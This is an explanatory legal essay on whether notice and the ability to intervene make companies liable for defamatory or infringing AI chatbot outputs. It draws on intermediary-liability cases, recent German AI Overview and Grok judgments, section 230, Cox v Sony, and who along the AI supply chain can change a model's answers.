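# Does the ability to intervene create responsibility for AI outputs?

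## The legal rule: responsibility after notice

Intermediary liability law determines when a company is responsible for material that other people made. An intermediary, such as an internet host or a search engine, carries, stores or finds material without writing it. Most legal systems do not expect intermediaries to review everything in advance, but they do expect them to respond to complaints. A complaint that identifies specific material and explains why it is unlawful or false is called a notice. If a company receives a notice and leaves the material up despite having the power to remove it, the company may have to pay for the harm that follows.

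People now make similar complaints about AI chatbots, which sometimes state falsehoods about real people. They again argue that the company knew, could have intervened, and did nothing. It is less clear whether the old rule fits, because a chatbot generates each answer anew. There is no stored page to delete, and the company can change future answers only indirectly, by filtering them, changing the chatbot's instructions or sources, or altering the model. This section starts with the rule as it stood before computers.

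### A verse on a golf club wall

In the 1930s, someone put up a typewritten verse on a wall of the Seaford Head Golf Club in the south of England. It hinted that a member, Edmund Byrne, was the person who had told the police about illegal gaming machines at the club, which had since been removed. The verse's author was unknown, so Byrne sued Robert and Aletta Deane, who ran the club and had left the verse up. He won forty shillings at the trial, according to *Provocative Verse Leads to Libel Action*, a 1936 newspaper report in the archive Papers Past.

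The Court of Appeal heard the case, *Byrne v Deane*, in 1937. In libel law, to publish a statement is to communicate it to someone other than the person it defames, and the Deanes had only failed to take a statement down. Lord Justice Greene held that a person can sometimes publish by doing nothing. The test was whether, on all the facts, the proper inference was that the defendant, by not removing the statement, "really made himself responsible for its continued presence in the place where it had ...". Turner (2014), in *Internet Defamation Law and Publication by Omission*, calls this the foundational test.

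The three judges did not fully agree on how the rule applied. According to the High Court of Australia's *Fairfax Media Publications Pty Ltd v Voller* (2021), two of them thought there was evidence that both Deanes had published the verse, because they had the power to remove it and chose to leave it. Lord Justice Slesser thought there was evidence against only the club's secretary, because the club's rules required the secretary's consent to any notice. Byrne lost anyway, because a majority held that calling a man a police informer cannot lower him in the eyes of good citizens and so the verse was not defamatory. The famous remarks about publication were therefore not needed for the result.

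Accounts of the case often add an exception for words that an owner could remove only at great trouble or expense. Greene does not mention trouble or expense in his test, so it is safer to treat the exception as an inference from the test than as a separate holding. The inference is fair because the test depends on what leaving the words in place shows about the owner, and how hard the words are to remove is part of that evidence. An owner who leaves up a sheet of paper that anyone could pull down in a second is probably content to have it there. If a vandal has cut the words so deep into a stone front that only demolition would remove them, the owner's inaction shows very little, since even an owner who strongly objected might leave them. Greene did accept that in some circumstances a person who leaves defamatory words in place does not publish them. The test does not settle how much expense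 is too much, and it could have the awkward effect of rewarding owners who choose walls that are hard to clean.

In later cases, knowledge and the power to intervene were not always enough to create responsibility. In *Urbanchich v Drummoyne Municipal Council*, an Australian case that Turner describes, posters on bus shelters at six locations showed a man beside Adolf Hitler, named him as the plaintiff and called him a war criminal. The plaintiff asked the transport authority to remove the posters, but they stayed up for another month. Justice Hunt held that the plaintiff had to show more than the authority's knowledge of the posters and opportunity to remove them. He also had to show that the authority had consented to the posters, adopted them or in some way ratified their presence. A jury could infer this from a failure to act within a reasonable time, but it did not have to. In the *Frawley*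 litigation, a teacher asked a school principal to block a defamatory website on the school's computers. The principal did not block it, but the jury still found that the principal had published nothing.

Rolph (2021) reads the golf club case more strictly in *Liability for the Publication of Third Party Comments*, arguing that the Deanes were potentially liable because they continued a stranger's wrong and so made it their own. The parallel is with nuisance, where a landowner who learns that a trespasser has created a nuisance on the land, and who has the power to deal with it, becomes liable by failing to do so within a reasonable time. No further sign of approval is necessary on this reading. The difference would matter to a company that answered every complaint with a sincere apology and then did nothing. Under Hunt's reading it could still argue that it had not approved of the material,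 but under Rolph's that argument would be of little help.

### The American rule and the first English internet case

The US version appears in the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow it but need not. Section 577(2), which Eugene Volokh quotes on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, covers a person who "intentionally and unreasonably fails to remove defamatory matter" that they know is displayed on land or chattels (movable property) they possess or control. That person is "subject to liability for its continued publication". The word "unreasonably" clearly leaves room to consider the burden of removal. The section also assumes that the words are on a physical thing that someone possesses or controls.

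American courts have differed over how far this rule extends. In *Murray v Wishart* (2014), the New Zealand Court of Appeal cites a 1952 California decision that failing to remove a defamatory statement from a tavern's bathroom wall within a reasonable time after a complaint amounted to publishing it again. An Ohio court in *Scott v. Hull* (1970) read earlier cases more narrowly. It found that the owners in those cases had done at least some positive act, because they kept inviting the public into premises where they knew the words were on view. In 2026, members of the American Law Institute approved, subject to amendments, a draft of the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* that covers failure to remove another's content in a separate section from distributors.

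In England, the Queen's Bench Division extended the rule to the internet in *Godfrey v Demon Internet Ltd* (1999). On 13 January 1997 an unknown person in the United States posted an obscene message to a Usenet newsgroup, an early kind of discussion forum, under the name of Laurence Godfrey, a physics lecturer. Copies spread automatically to other providers, including Demon, a British internet company. On 17 January Godfrey faxed Demon to say the message was forged and ask for its removal. Nobody disputed that Demon could have deleted the message, but the company left it on its server until it expired about ten days later.

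Demon argued that it merely owned an electronic device through which messages passed. Mr Justice Morland held instead that Demon had chosen to receive and store the newsgroup, and that it published the message each time a subscriber opened it, much as a bookseller publishes a libel by selling the book. The Defamation Act 1996 offered a defence to a company that was not the author, editor or commercial publisher, that took reasonable care, and that had no reason to believe it was helping to publish a libel. Demon met the first condition but could not meet the other two from 17 January. The journalism site HoldtheFrontPage reported that the parties later settled, with an apology, £15,000 in damages and Godfrey's costs.

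Morland also relied on the Lord Chancellor's statement to Parliament that, under the Act, a plaintiff should keep the right to sue a defendant who knew it might be wronging the plaintiff and misjudged the plaintiff's chances in court. So a company that misjudges a complaint is liable for its mistake. The cheapest way to avoid that liability is to remove whatever anyone complains about, true or false.

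### What the statutes say

Legislatures have since written much of this into law, usually as a safe harbour. A safe harbour protects a company from liability only while the company meets its conditions.

In the United States, section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) protects hosts from damages for users' copyright infringement. To keep this protection, a host must promptly remove infringing material once it knows of the infringement, knows of facts that make it apparent, or receives a proper notice. The host must also not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. Search engines have a similar protection for their links.

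Article 6 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) covers all illegal content, including libel where national law prohibits it. A host is not liable for what it stores at a user's request if it has no actual knowledge that the content is illegal, or if it promptly removes or blocks the content after learning that it is. For damages claims, awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent counts as knowledge.

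In the US, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) instead forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, with exceptions for copyright, federal crime and a few other matters. Since *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), most courts have held that this protection continues after the service receives notice. Godfrey would therefore have had no libel claim against Demon in the US, no matter how often he notified it. For other people's words online, section 230 displaces the duty that section 577(2) imposes on the owner of a wall.

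### Ending an immunity and creating a liability

The fact that a company was told and could have acted can support the conclusion either that it loses an immunity or that it becomes liable. People often confuse these two conclusions.

When a host loses a safe harbour, it loses an immunity, but a claimant must still show that the host is liable for a legal wrong. Suppose a film studio sends a host a notice about a video that uses a clip lawfully, and the host ignores it. The host may have lost the protection of section 512, but it owes the studio nothing, because nobody has infringed anything. The Act expressly provides that failing to qualify for the safe harbour does not count against a host's other defences. Likewise, according to the recitals of the Digital Services Act, its rules establish when a provider cannot be liable, while other EU or national law determines when it can.

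*Byrne v Deane* makes the stronger claim that knowledge and control can together turn inaction into publication. Before the Deanes knew of the verse on the wall they controlled, they needed no immunity, because they had done nothing that could make them liable for libel.

In *Godfrey*, Morland treated Demon as a publisher from the first time a subscriber opened the message, and the fax only removed Demon's defence. The judgment is easy to misread on this point because he quoted Greene's test with approval. The same rule appears in the older law of booksellers and news vendors. Liability for publishing a libel originally did not depend on fault. The judges in *Voller* recall a printer's servant of 1728 who was convicted for clapping down the press, though there was little or no evidence that he knew what the paper said. From 1885 the courts excused distributors who neither knew nor had reason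 to know of the libel, but they lost that excuse once they had notice.

Notice is therefore necessary only for someone who would not otherwise be a publisher. Inforrm (2013), a blog on media law, reports that Hong Kong's highest court read the notice-board cases to mean that the occupier of a property is not a publisher of a stranger's words before becoming aware of them. The same court held that the operators of an online discussion forum were in a different position because they had encouraged people to post, and so had taken part from the outset.

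Courts have split over Facebook pages in this way. In *Murray v Wishart*, a page had attracted some 250,000 comments, and the trial judge thought it enough that the host ought to have known defamatory ones were likely. The appeal court found no support for that in the old cases and read *Byrne v Deane* as requiring actual knowledge. In *Voller*, the Australian judges held that newspapers and a broadcaster published readers' comments on their pages whether or not they knew of them, because they had invited the comments and so helped to communicate them. Rolph had objected before that judgment that a defendant's purpose in running a forum should not decide whether it is a publisher, and that the golf club analysis should be open to internet companies too. The objection has some force, since a golf club also puts up notice boards so that people will read them. But under the Australian approach,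 liability at least rests on something the defendant did, which makes it easier to explain than liability for doing nothing.

### Why knowing and being able might be enough

The first reason for liability after notice is that knowledge changes what inaction shows. Until the Deanes saw the verse, its presence on the wall showed nothing about them. After that, they chose, or at least tolerated, each further day it stayed up. The second reason is practical and rests on control. Whoever runs the building can easily end the harm, while the victim has no right to go in and do so and may never find the author. Without this liability, a known and easily preventable injury would continue simply because the one person entitled to stop it chose not to make the effort.

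As it stands, this argument would make too many people responsible. Any member of the golf club who walked past the wall knew about the verse and could have pulled it down, but nobody thinks that the whole membership published it. Many people who could prevent a harm have no legal duty to do so, and Rolph stresses that the common law is reluctant to hold anyone liable for merely failing to act or for a stranger's wrong. He quotes Justice Dixon's general rule that a person has no duty to control another to prevent damage to a third. The exceptions depend on some special relationship.

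So the ability to intervene, meaning the practical and legal power to stop or change something, however burdensome that would be, is not enough to create responsibility. The defendant must also have some earlier connection to the harm. The Deanes had authority over the wall, and Demon had chosen to stock the newsgroup. A company that trains a chatbot and offers it to the public has, on the face of it, a closer connection to the chatbot's sentences than the Deanes or Demon had to a stranger's. It is therefore odd to start with a rule meant to reach people who were only marginally involved in someone else's wrong.

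### An answer that nobody stores

A language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, generates answers using weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, adjusted during training. When a user types a question, software divides the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the tokens and the weights to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete, so the same question can produce a different answer a minute later. No entry in the weights reads "convicted of fraud". The model's tendency to produce those words after certain questions arises from numbers that also contribute to countless other answers. Some related material may be stored outside the model, such as a web page that the chatbot consulted or the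 company's log of the conversation. Taking down the web page may help if it caused the false answer, but deleting the log does not make the next answer any less likely to be false.

In a hypothetical case, users ask a chatbot about a certain roofer 10,000 times a year. In 2% of its answers, or 200 a year, the chatbot falsely says that the roofer was convicted of fraud. Each false answer costs the roofer $1,000, mostly in lost work, for a total of $200,000 a year.

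When the roofer complains, the company cannot do what the Deanes could have done, and it may not even see the problem. An employee who asks the chatbot the question once has a 98% chance of getting a harmless answer. Assuming each answer is independent, the employee would have to ask 35 times to have a better than even chance of getting the false one. Meanwhile, somebody gets a false answer roughly every other day.

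Suppose the complaint arrives halfway through the year and the company does nothing. If liability begins with notice, the roofer can claim $100,000 for the 100 false answers given after the complaint, provided the company could reasonably have prevented them, but nothing for the 100 given before it. If the company counts as the publisher of its chatbot's words from the start and has no immunity, the roofer could claim the full $200,000 for all 200 answers, subject to proving whatever fault libel law requires.

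## Whether the rule applies when the words are the model's own

The rules on notice are meant for intermediaries, so a court has to decide whether a company was acting as one before it can ask what the company did after a complaint. If the words are the company's own, it is in the position of whoever typed the verse at the golf club, and the law has much less reason to wait for a complaint. Chatbot output fits neither case well, because no employee chose the words and no outsider wrote them. Several German courts faced this choice in 2025 and 2026 and disagreed.

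### The Munich judgment

Google's AI Overviews are short texts above the ordinary search results. A language model writes them by summarising pages that the search engine has found, and adds links to those pages. The claimants in LG München I (2026), a judgment of a regional court in Munich, were two publishing companies. One runs an online shop for twelve publishing brands and owns the other, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history.

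On 20 January 2026 someone searched for the shop's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's own autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and said the business was known for dubious practices. It linked the publishers to other companies, claimed that they lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge, listed the features of the supposed scam and gave advice on how to respond. A second search on 26 January produced a different overview, which also claimed that the shop billed people based on telephone calls that had never taken place. The first source the overviews cited was a law firm's warning about another business, and it did not mention the publishers.

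The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not deal with complaints sent to that address and pointed to an online form, so the lawyers resubmitted the complaint there. On 10 February a search still produced an overview similar in its main points. On 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment the overviews had changed, and some warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

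Google's defence relied on a distinction in German law between two kinds of *Störer*, people who interfere with someone else's rights. A direct interferer causes the harm by its own conduct. An indirect interferer contributes to harm done by someone else, for example by supporting or exploiting that person's act, and had the legal power to prevent the act. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH), had held in 2018 that a search engine is normally an indirect interferer and doesn't have to act until it receives specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first sight.

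Google argued that this rule covered AI Overviews because they only displayed other people's information automatically, and users could see this from the links. It also argued that the complaints had not met the standard, because nobody could tell at a glance that the publishers had no connection with the other companies, and the complaints had not explained why the remaining statements were false. Google produced negative customer reviews that it said supported some of those statements.

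The court rejected this on 28 May 2026 and treated Google as a direct interferer. It noted that the overview answered the question in its own words, under headings that appeared on none of the linked pages. Above all, the overview connected the publishers with the dubious company, which none of those pages did. The court also thought the reasons for protecting search engines did not apply. The BGH had protected them because the internet would be unusable without them, whereas people can find their way around with a list of links and no summary.

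Google had argued that users know they should not trust AI answers blindly and can check them against the links. The court compared the overview to a newspaper headline. German law holds a newspaper responsible for a headline that makes a complete statement, because many people read no further. The judges added that a summary would be much less useful if everybody had to check all its sources.

The publishers won an interim injunction against all but two of the statements they had complained of, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. One of the two statements appeared in neither overview. The other said that the publishers worked with a certain debt collector. The court did not consider this claim damaging enough to require Google to prove it, and the publishers had not disproved it. Google told Reuters that it planned to appeal and that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors"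 (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

### How control supports the finding of authorship

The judgment is about authorship, but the court relied on Google's control throughout. It attributed the overview to Google partly because only Google could influence the AI it offered and its algorithms. In distinguishing the search engine cases, the court said that Google could check the overview, at least by comparing it with its source pages. It also refused to limit Google's duty to obvious violations, because Google could make that comparison without contacting the pages' operators.

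The first of these reasons is the weakest, at least on its own. Google is also the only company that can change the algorithm that ranks ordinary search results, yet German law treats those results as other people's content. So influence over an algorithm cannot be enough to make its output the company's own words. It can be enough when combined with the court's other point, that the statement did not exist until Google's system produced it. Somebody has to answer for a new statement, and only the company that built and runs the system can. The court noted that otherwise the publishers could sue Google only if the falsehood was obvious, and they could not sue the linked websites, which had never said these things.

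Comparing an answer with its sources can show whether the sources support a statement but not whether it is true, and the court held Google responsible for truth. Some of the accusations, such as ignoring written enquiries, may have come from reviews by unhappy customers. The court held that Google had made even these accusations its own by basing new statements on them, that Google had to show they were true, and that anonymous reviews did not do so. A company could therefore lose even if it carried out the check the court had in mind and found support for every sentence.

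The chatbot may also invent the roofer's fraud conviction from its weights alone, without consulting any web page, which leaves no source to compare its output with. This strengthens the argument from authorship, because the chatbot isn't restating a third party's text. But it weakens the argument that the company could easily have checked, because an employee would have to find out independently whether the roofer has a conviction. Both arguments supported liability in the Munich case because AI Overviews cite their sources, but they won't always lead to the same conclusion.

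The court also did not give Google the full protection an author would get. German constitutional law strongly protects opinions, and the court classed some of the accusations as opinions. But it gave Google's interest in free expression less weight because an algorithm had produced the text, which did not express a conviction anybody had formed. It is somewhat uncomfortable to treat a company as the speaker when someone sues it but deny it a speaker's full rights. The court's next reason, that an opinion deserves less protection when it rests on false facts, is probably the better justification.

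### The autocomplete judgment of 2013

In *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013), the BGH had already dealt with words that a machine put together. The search engine had suggested adding "Scientology" or "fraud" to the full name of a man, R.S. The court held that such suggestions could violate a person's rights and sent the case back to the lower court.

The judgment did not treat Google as an ordinary intermediary. The suggestions came from Google's own program, which processed what earlier users had typed and formed combinations of words. *Google Autocomplete, VI ZR 269/12*, an entry in Stanford University's WILMap database of intermediary law, summarises the court as holding that Google created content and so could not use the statutory protection for intermediaries. The BGH still gave Google something close to the rule on notice. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Google did not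 generally have to check suggestions in advance, but had to prevent further violations of that kind once someone told it of an unlawful suggestion.

The court reached this position by faulting Google only for failing to take adequate precautions against harmful suggestions, not for developing and using the software. The wrong was therefore an omission, and German law limits responsibility for omissions. In a passage that LG München I quotes, the BGH said that a person is responsible only if they could have prevented the harm and could reasonably have been expected to do so. Courts should consider, among other things, whether the person controls the source of the harm or can influence someone who is able to end it. This is the clearest statement in any of these cases that ability is part of the test for liability. It also treats ability as a limit on liability rather than the reason for it,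 which in this case was Google's own program.

The Munich judges thought that AI Overviews went well beyond autocomplete because an overview formulates an answer, while autocomplete only proposes a question. The difference is real, since a user who sees "R.S. fraud" in a search box may conclude only that other people have been asking, but it does not settle whether the wrong is an act or an omission. Google acts when it runs a model and shows readers the model's claim that a publisher cheats its customers. It is just as accurate to say that Google runs a generally lawful service and failed to prevent one bad answer, which is how the BGH described autocomplete. Google's inability to prevent the answer is no defence to an order to stop under the first description, but it may be a complete defence under the second.

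The Munich court said that a company might only be required to check a particular statement after someone had pointed out that it could be unlawful. It did not have to decide this, because the publishers had complained twice and Google had still not compared the overview with its sources. So although the court called Google a direct interferer, it never had to apply that label to a company that had received no complaint. In practice, the label removed the condition that the violation be obvious. That probably decided the case, since Google could not have seen at a glance that the publishers had no connection with the other companies.

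### Two other German answers

In LG Hamburg (2025), a much shorter order dated 23 September 2025, a regional court prohibited xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, from repeating a claim Grok had made about Campact, a campaigning association. Grok has an account on the social network X and answers people there in public. On 6 August 2025 it replied to a user with a list of German organisations that it described as heavily dependent on state funding. The list included Campact, with a "high share" of federal money. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

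The Regional Court Hamburg held that xAI was responsible for Grok's statements because it ran the account, and that it had in any case made them its own by presenting them there. It made no difference that an AI had written them. If anything, readers would trust them more because Grok described its statements as based on facts. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, a law firm's summary, notes that xAI had the burden of proving the claim true and made no submission on the point.

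This order is weak authority because it runs to only a few paragraphs, nobody argued the other side, and it does not discuss notice or xAI's ability to control Grok. The facts were also easier than those in Munich, since Grok's reply was a post on a page and was still there when the court decided. xAI was in much the same position as the Deanes because it could take the post down. That does not mean it could prevent Grok from writing the same thing to the next user.

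Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II's *Urteil vom 01.06.2026* (2026) took a very different view of Google's control. A perfume distributor had objected to AI Overviews and Google's conversational AI Mode naming its brands when users asked for cheap imitations. European trademark law prohibits a company only from *using* a mark in its own commercial communication. The Court of Justice of the European Union has interpreted use to require active conduct and direct or indirect control over the act, on the sensible ground that a court can order someone to stop only if they are able to.

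The Berlin court found that Google lacked this control and ruled against the distributor. In the court's view, Google had merely created a new format for search results. The text's content depended on which third-party information matched the query according to patterns the AI had recognised, and Google neither steered the content nor influenced the choice of sources. The court held that reasonable users would understand this without a disclaimer.

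A narrow reading can reconcile the two judgments. The Berlin court applied trademark law, under which a company can display a mark without "using" it in the legal sense. The perfume overviews apparently reported comparisons that the linked websites had made, and no one complained that the AI had invented anything. The distributor told the court that its case did not concern whether Google had failed to act after learning of other people's violations, so the judgment does not decide that question.

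The two courts disagree on control, however, apparently because they use the word differently. The Berlin judges asked whether Google had determined the content of these particular answers. It had not, in the sense that nobody at Google decided to recommend an imitation perfume. The Munich judges asked whether Google could determine how the system behaves in general. It can, because it chooses the model and the instructions that the model follows. The ability to intervene, as courts have understood it since *Byrne v Deane*, is closer to this general control. The Deanes did not choose the words of the verse, but nobody thought they therefore lacked control over the wall.

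Lawyers have read these cases in opposite ways. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging on liability. Besides Munich and Hamburg, he cites a Frankfurt court that in September 2025 accepted such liability in principle under competition law, and a higher court in Hamm that on 12 May 2026 based a similar duty on unfair-competition law. He does not mention the Berlin judgment, which partly contradicts this pattern. The law firm Grünecker prefers Berlin's approach. Its *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) argues that search engines have always selected and arranged information automatically, and that treating every generated answer as the provider's statement could encourage companies to suppress too much. That concern is fair, but it does not explain who should answer for an accusation that appears in none of the sources. The BGH may settle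 some of this, since the Hamm court has allowed an appeal to it.

### Section 230 and generated text

In the United States the same choice depends mostly on the wording of section 230, which gives immunity only for information supplied by "another information content provider." The statute defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. If a company is even partly responsible for creating its chatbot's answer, the immunity does not cover that answer.

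One argument for immunity is that a model learns from text other people wrote, often summarises pages other people published, and produces nothing until a user asks. The company itself writes nothing about the roofer. Courts have also protected companies whose programs rearranged other people's words in misleading ways. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man found that Google's preview of a page ran his name together with the end of an unrelated entry about indecency with a child. The Sixth Circuit federal appeals court held that section 230 protected Google, even though Google had shortened the text automatically and had left it up after he complained. The Munich case is similar, because software confused two parties there too.

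Defenders of immunity can also rely on the usual test for whether a website has helped to develop unlawful content. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit asked whether the site had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. It held that the site had done this by requiring users to state their sex and whether they had children and using the answers to match them for housing, but not by providing an empty box for comments. Defenders can argue that a chatbot is more like the empty box, because the company designed it to answer any question and did nothing to encourage false accusations in particular.

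The opposing argument is that a language model composes its own sentences, whereas the software in *O'Kroley* cut and joined text that was already on a page. When a model generates the claim that the roofer was convicted of fraud, it adds the unlawful part itself, and the roofer has no other provider to sue. At the hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI which generates content goes beyond picking, choosing or analysing what others have written, and so would not be protected. The court then decided the case without interpreting section 230. The two legislators who wrote the provision, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, have also said that it should not cover generative AI, though courts give little weight to what legislators say long after a law has passed.

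The comparison with the empty box also seems to fail, because a user types the defamatory comment into the box, while the roofer's customer typed only a question. The material contribution test depends on who supplied what makes the content unlawful, and here the model did. The stronger argument for immunity is that a company facing liability for any error about a named person may refuse to answer questions about people at all. Congress may well want to weigh that risk, but it is hard to read that concern into the words "in whole or in part".

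Whether section 230 applies could reasonably differ from one sentence to the next. If a chatbot accurately quotes a newspaper article that falsely accuses the roofer, the accusation is the newspaper's and section 230 may well apply, but it should not apply if the chatbot invents the accusation. An overview like the one in Munich would contain both kinds of sentence, because some of the complaints about customer service may have come from real reviews while the link to the dubious company was made up. A judge would therefore have to go through the overview line by line.

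The classification has more extreme consequences in the United States than in Germany. If section 230 covers the roofer's case, he can recover nothing, even for false answers that the company gives after confirming that his complaint is right. Otherwise, the company faces ordinary libel law as the publisher of its own words.

### *Cox v. Sony*: knowledge and inaction are not enough

Section 230 does not apply to copyright, so other rules govern complaints that a model reproduces copyrighted work. The US Supreme Court changed those rules considerably on 25 March 2026 in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

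Cox sells internet access. Sony and other music companies hired MarkMonitor to find people sharing music illegally, and relied on more than 163,000 of its notices about infringement by Cox's customers. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), the music companies argued that Cox knowingly kept repeat infringers online to keep their subscriptions, although it disconnected customers who did not pay. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. An appeals court ordered a new assessment of damages but upheld Cox's liability for contributory infringement, which is responsibility for someone else's infringement because of one's own part in it.

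The Supreme Court reversed this. According to Kirkland & Ellis (2026), Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion held that a company is not liable for "merely providing a service to the general public" while knowing that some people will use it to infringe. A company is contributorily liable only if it induced the infringement, a basis the court had applied to file-sharing software in *Grokster*, or sold a service tailored to infringement. Cox had done neither, since internet access has many lawful uses. Ochoa, in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that the majority also seems to have rejected a lower-court test that required only knowledge and a material contribution.

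All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* records that Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed only with the result. She would also have left open liability for aiding and abetting, the common law rule for people who knowingly help a wrongdoer. The law firm Knobbe Martens reports her concern that the majority's rule could undermine the incentives in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. A company that would not be liable anyway has little reason to do what the Act's safe harbour requires.

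*Cox* rejects the rule on notice about as directly as one could expect. Cox had received thousands of complaints and could have disconnected the customers concerned, as it did when customers failed to pay. The majority held that knowing about the infringement and continuing to provide the service did not make Cox responsible.

But Cox could only cut off a household or leave it connected, and cutting it off would also have ended that household's lawful use. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) notes that the company had no direct control over how people used its connections. A developer that can block one song's lyrics in a chatbot's answers has a more precise remedy, although the majority's rule does not seem to depend on that precision.

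The more important limit is that *Cox* concerns copies that other people made. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the lyrics of a recent song and the model produces them in full. If the user made the copy and the company only supplied the means, *Cox* applies, and the company is probably not liable unless it encouraged such requests or tailored its service to them. If the company made the copy, it is the direct infringer and *Cox* does not protect it. US copyright law does not require a direct infringer to know that it is infringing, so the company could be liable from the first copy. American courts often ask whose deliberate act caused the copying, a test they developed for services such as remote video recorders, where a customer presses a button and the company's machine makes the copy. The test is harder to apply when the customer asks a question and the machine supplies the text.

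In a judgment of 11 November 2025 against OpenAI, a different chamber of the Munich court held, in a case about song lyrics, that the operators of a language model are liable for infringing outputs because they control the act of copying. According to the headnotes in Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian state's legal database, control can pass to a user who provokes the output, but simple prompts are not enough. The database lists an appeal to Munich's higher regional court. If American judges took the same approach, *Cox* would matter mainly in cases where users go to some trouble to extract a text.

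*Cox* also did not change vicarious liability, a separate doctrine whose test explicitly includes the ability to intervene. It applies to a company that has the right and ability to supervise an infringer and profits directly from the infringement. The appeals court had already cleared Cox on that ground, as Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* records, and the Supreme Court considered only contributory liability. Here too, the ability to intervene is not enough to create liability, because the company must also profit directly.

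### What the classification changes

Where the law holds an intermediary liable, it does so partly because the intermediary could intervene. An intermediary that had no reasonable way of stopping the words may have committed no wrong. A company therefore has good reason to argue first that it is an intermediary and then that it could not have stopped the words.

The second argument does not fully settle whether an author is responsible, because an author can be responsible as soon as the words are published. A newspaper that prints a false story cannot escape responsibility by showing that it cannot recall the copies, since the story and the harm were its own when the story went out. Likewise, a company that counts as the author of a chatbot's answers can be responsible for them before anyone complains.

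Ability still matters when the company is the author, but at later stages, such as deciding fault. A German court can order a direct interferer to stop without finding it at fault, as LG München I pointed out, but damages generally require at least negligence. In US libel law, a private person such as the roofer must usually prove negligence too, and a public figure must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Lack of fault was one of the grounds on which OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* in 2025. If no careful developer could have prevented the false answer, the company may not have been negligent in giving it, though it may have been negligent in offering a product that gives such answers. After a complaint, the company will find it much harder to plead ignorance, so notice, which an intermediary treats as the start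 of its responsibility, serves mainly as evidence against an author.

The other stage is the remedy, where a court that orders a company never to repeat a statement has to consider whether the company can comply. German courts fine a company for breaching such an order only if it was at fault. A developer that did everything possible and still saw the statement reappear could therefore contest the fine, but it would no longer be arguing about whose words they were.

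Google had developed the AI, ran it and displayed its answers on its own page, so the Munich court did not have to decide which of these activities made Google the author. With many chatbots, several companies divide these activities among themselves, and some have more power than others to change what the model says.

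## Who is able to change the output

In *Byrne v Deane*, one judge doubted that both of the people who ran the golf club had power over its walls. Several companies can often change a chatbot's answer, and one may be able to make a correction that the others cannot. A court has to find out what each company could have done before it can hold any of them responsible for not acting.

### The people along the supply chain

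*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) divides the making of an AI answer into eight stages, which it calls the generative-AI supply chain. People create works, which somebody converts into digital files and collects into a training dataset. A developer trains a model on the dataset. That developer or another company may then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples to suit a particular purpose. A company deploys the model by building it into software that people can use, and the software generates answers to their prompts. The last stage is alignment, in which developers adjust the model and its software in response to ratings of prompts and answers, though they also do this before deployment.

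Lee and colleagues drew this map to study copyright, and they leave open who should be liable. It is also useful for libel, because it shows where somebody could have acted differently. Suppose a local newspaper once confused the roofer with a convicted fraudster of the same name. The newspaper can correct its article, which will help if the chatbot looks the article up before answering, but not if the model learned the error in training. A company that compiles training data can delete the article from its dataset, but this only helps with models trained later. The developer can alter the weights. A company that fine-tunes the model can alter its own version, and if its own examples introduced the error, it can go back to the model it started from.

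The deployer usually writes the system instructions, a standing text that the software gives the model before each user's question. It may also choose the retrieved sources, web pages or documents that the software looks up and passes to the model, and it may run an output filter, a separate program that checks the answer and blocks or replaces it. A website that hosts weights for download can delete the file, but that doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded. A user can tell the chatbot that it is wrong, but this normally affects only that user's own conversations.

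The easiest way to find out who can change an output is to trace one false answer back from the screen. The last company able to stop the answer is the one that could have filtered it before it reached the reader. Further back, it could have been changed by whoever wrote the model's instructions, then whoever chose its sources, then whoever controls the copy of the weights that produced it. One company may fill all these roles.

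### Three ways to offer one model

Who can change a model's output depends mostly on where the model runs. A developer may offer the model in its own chatbot, or let another company send questions to it over the internet and show the answers in that company's product. The developer may also publish the weights, so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. The table shows who can normally make each change.

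| What to change | Developer's own chatbot | Another company's product, with the model on the developer's computers | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Developer; also the deployer, if the developer sells fine-tuning | Whoever runs the copy |
| System instructions | Developer | Deployer, within the developer's limits | Whoever runs the copy |
| Retrieved sources | Developer | Deployer; also the developer, if the product uses its search tool | Whoever runs the copy |
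| Output filter | Developer | Either company | Whoever runs the copy |

Disputes are most likely over the middle column. The developer can change the model's weights, but the change may not reach the deployer's product immediately, because developers often let customers stay on a fixed version of a model. The deployer's instructions pass through the developer's computers, so the developer could in theory override them, but its contract may not allow that.

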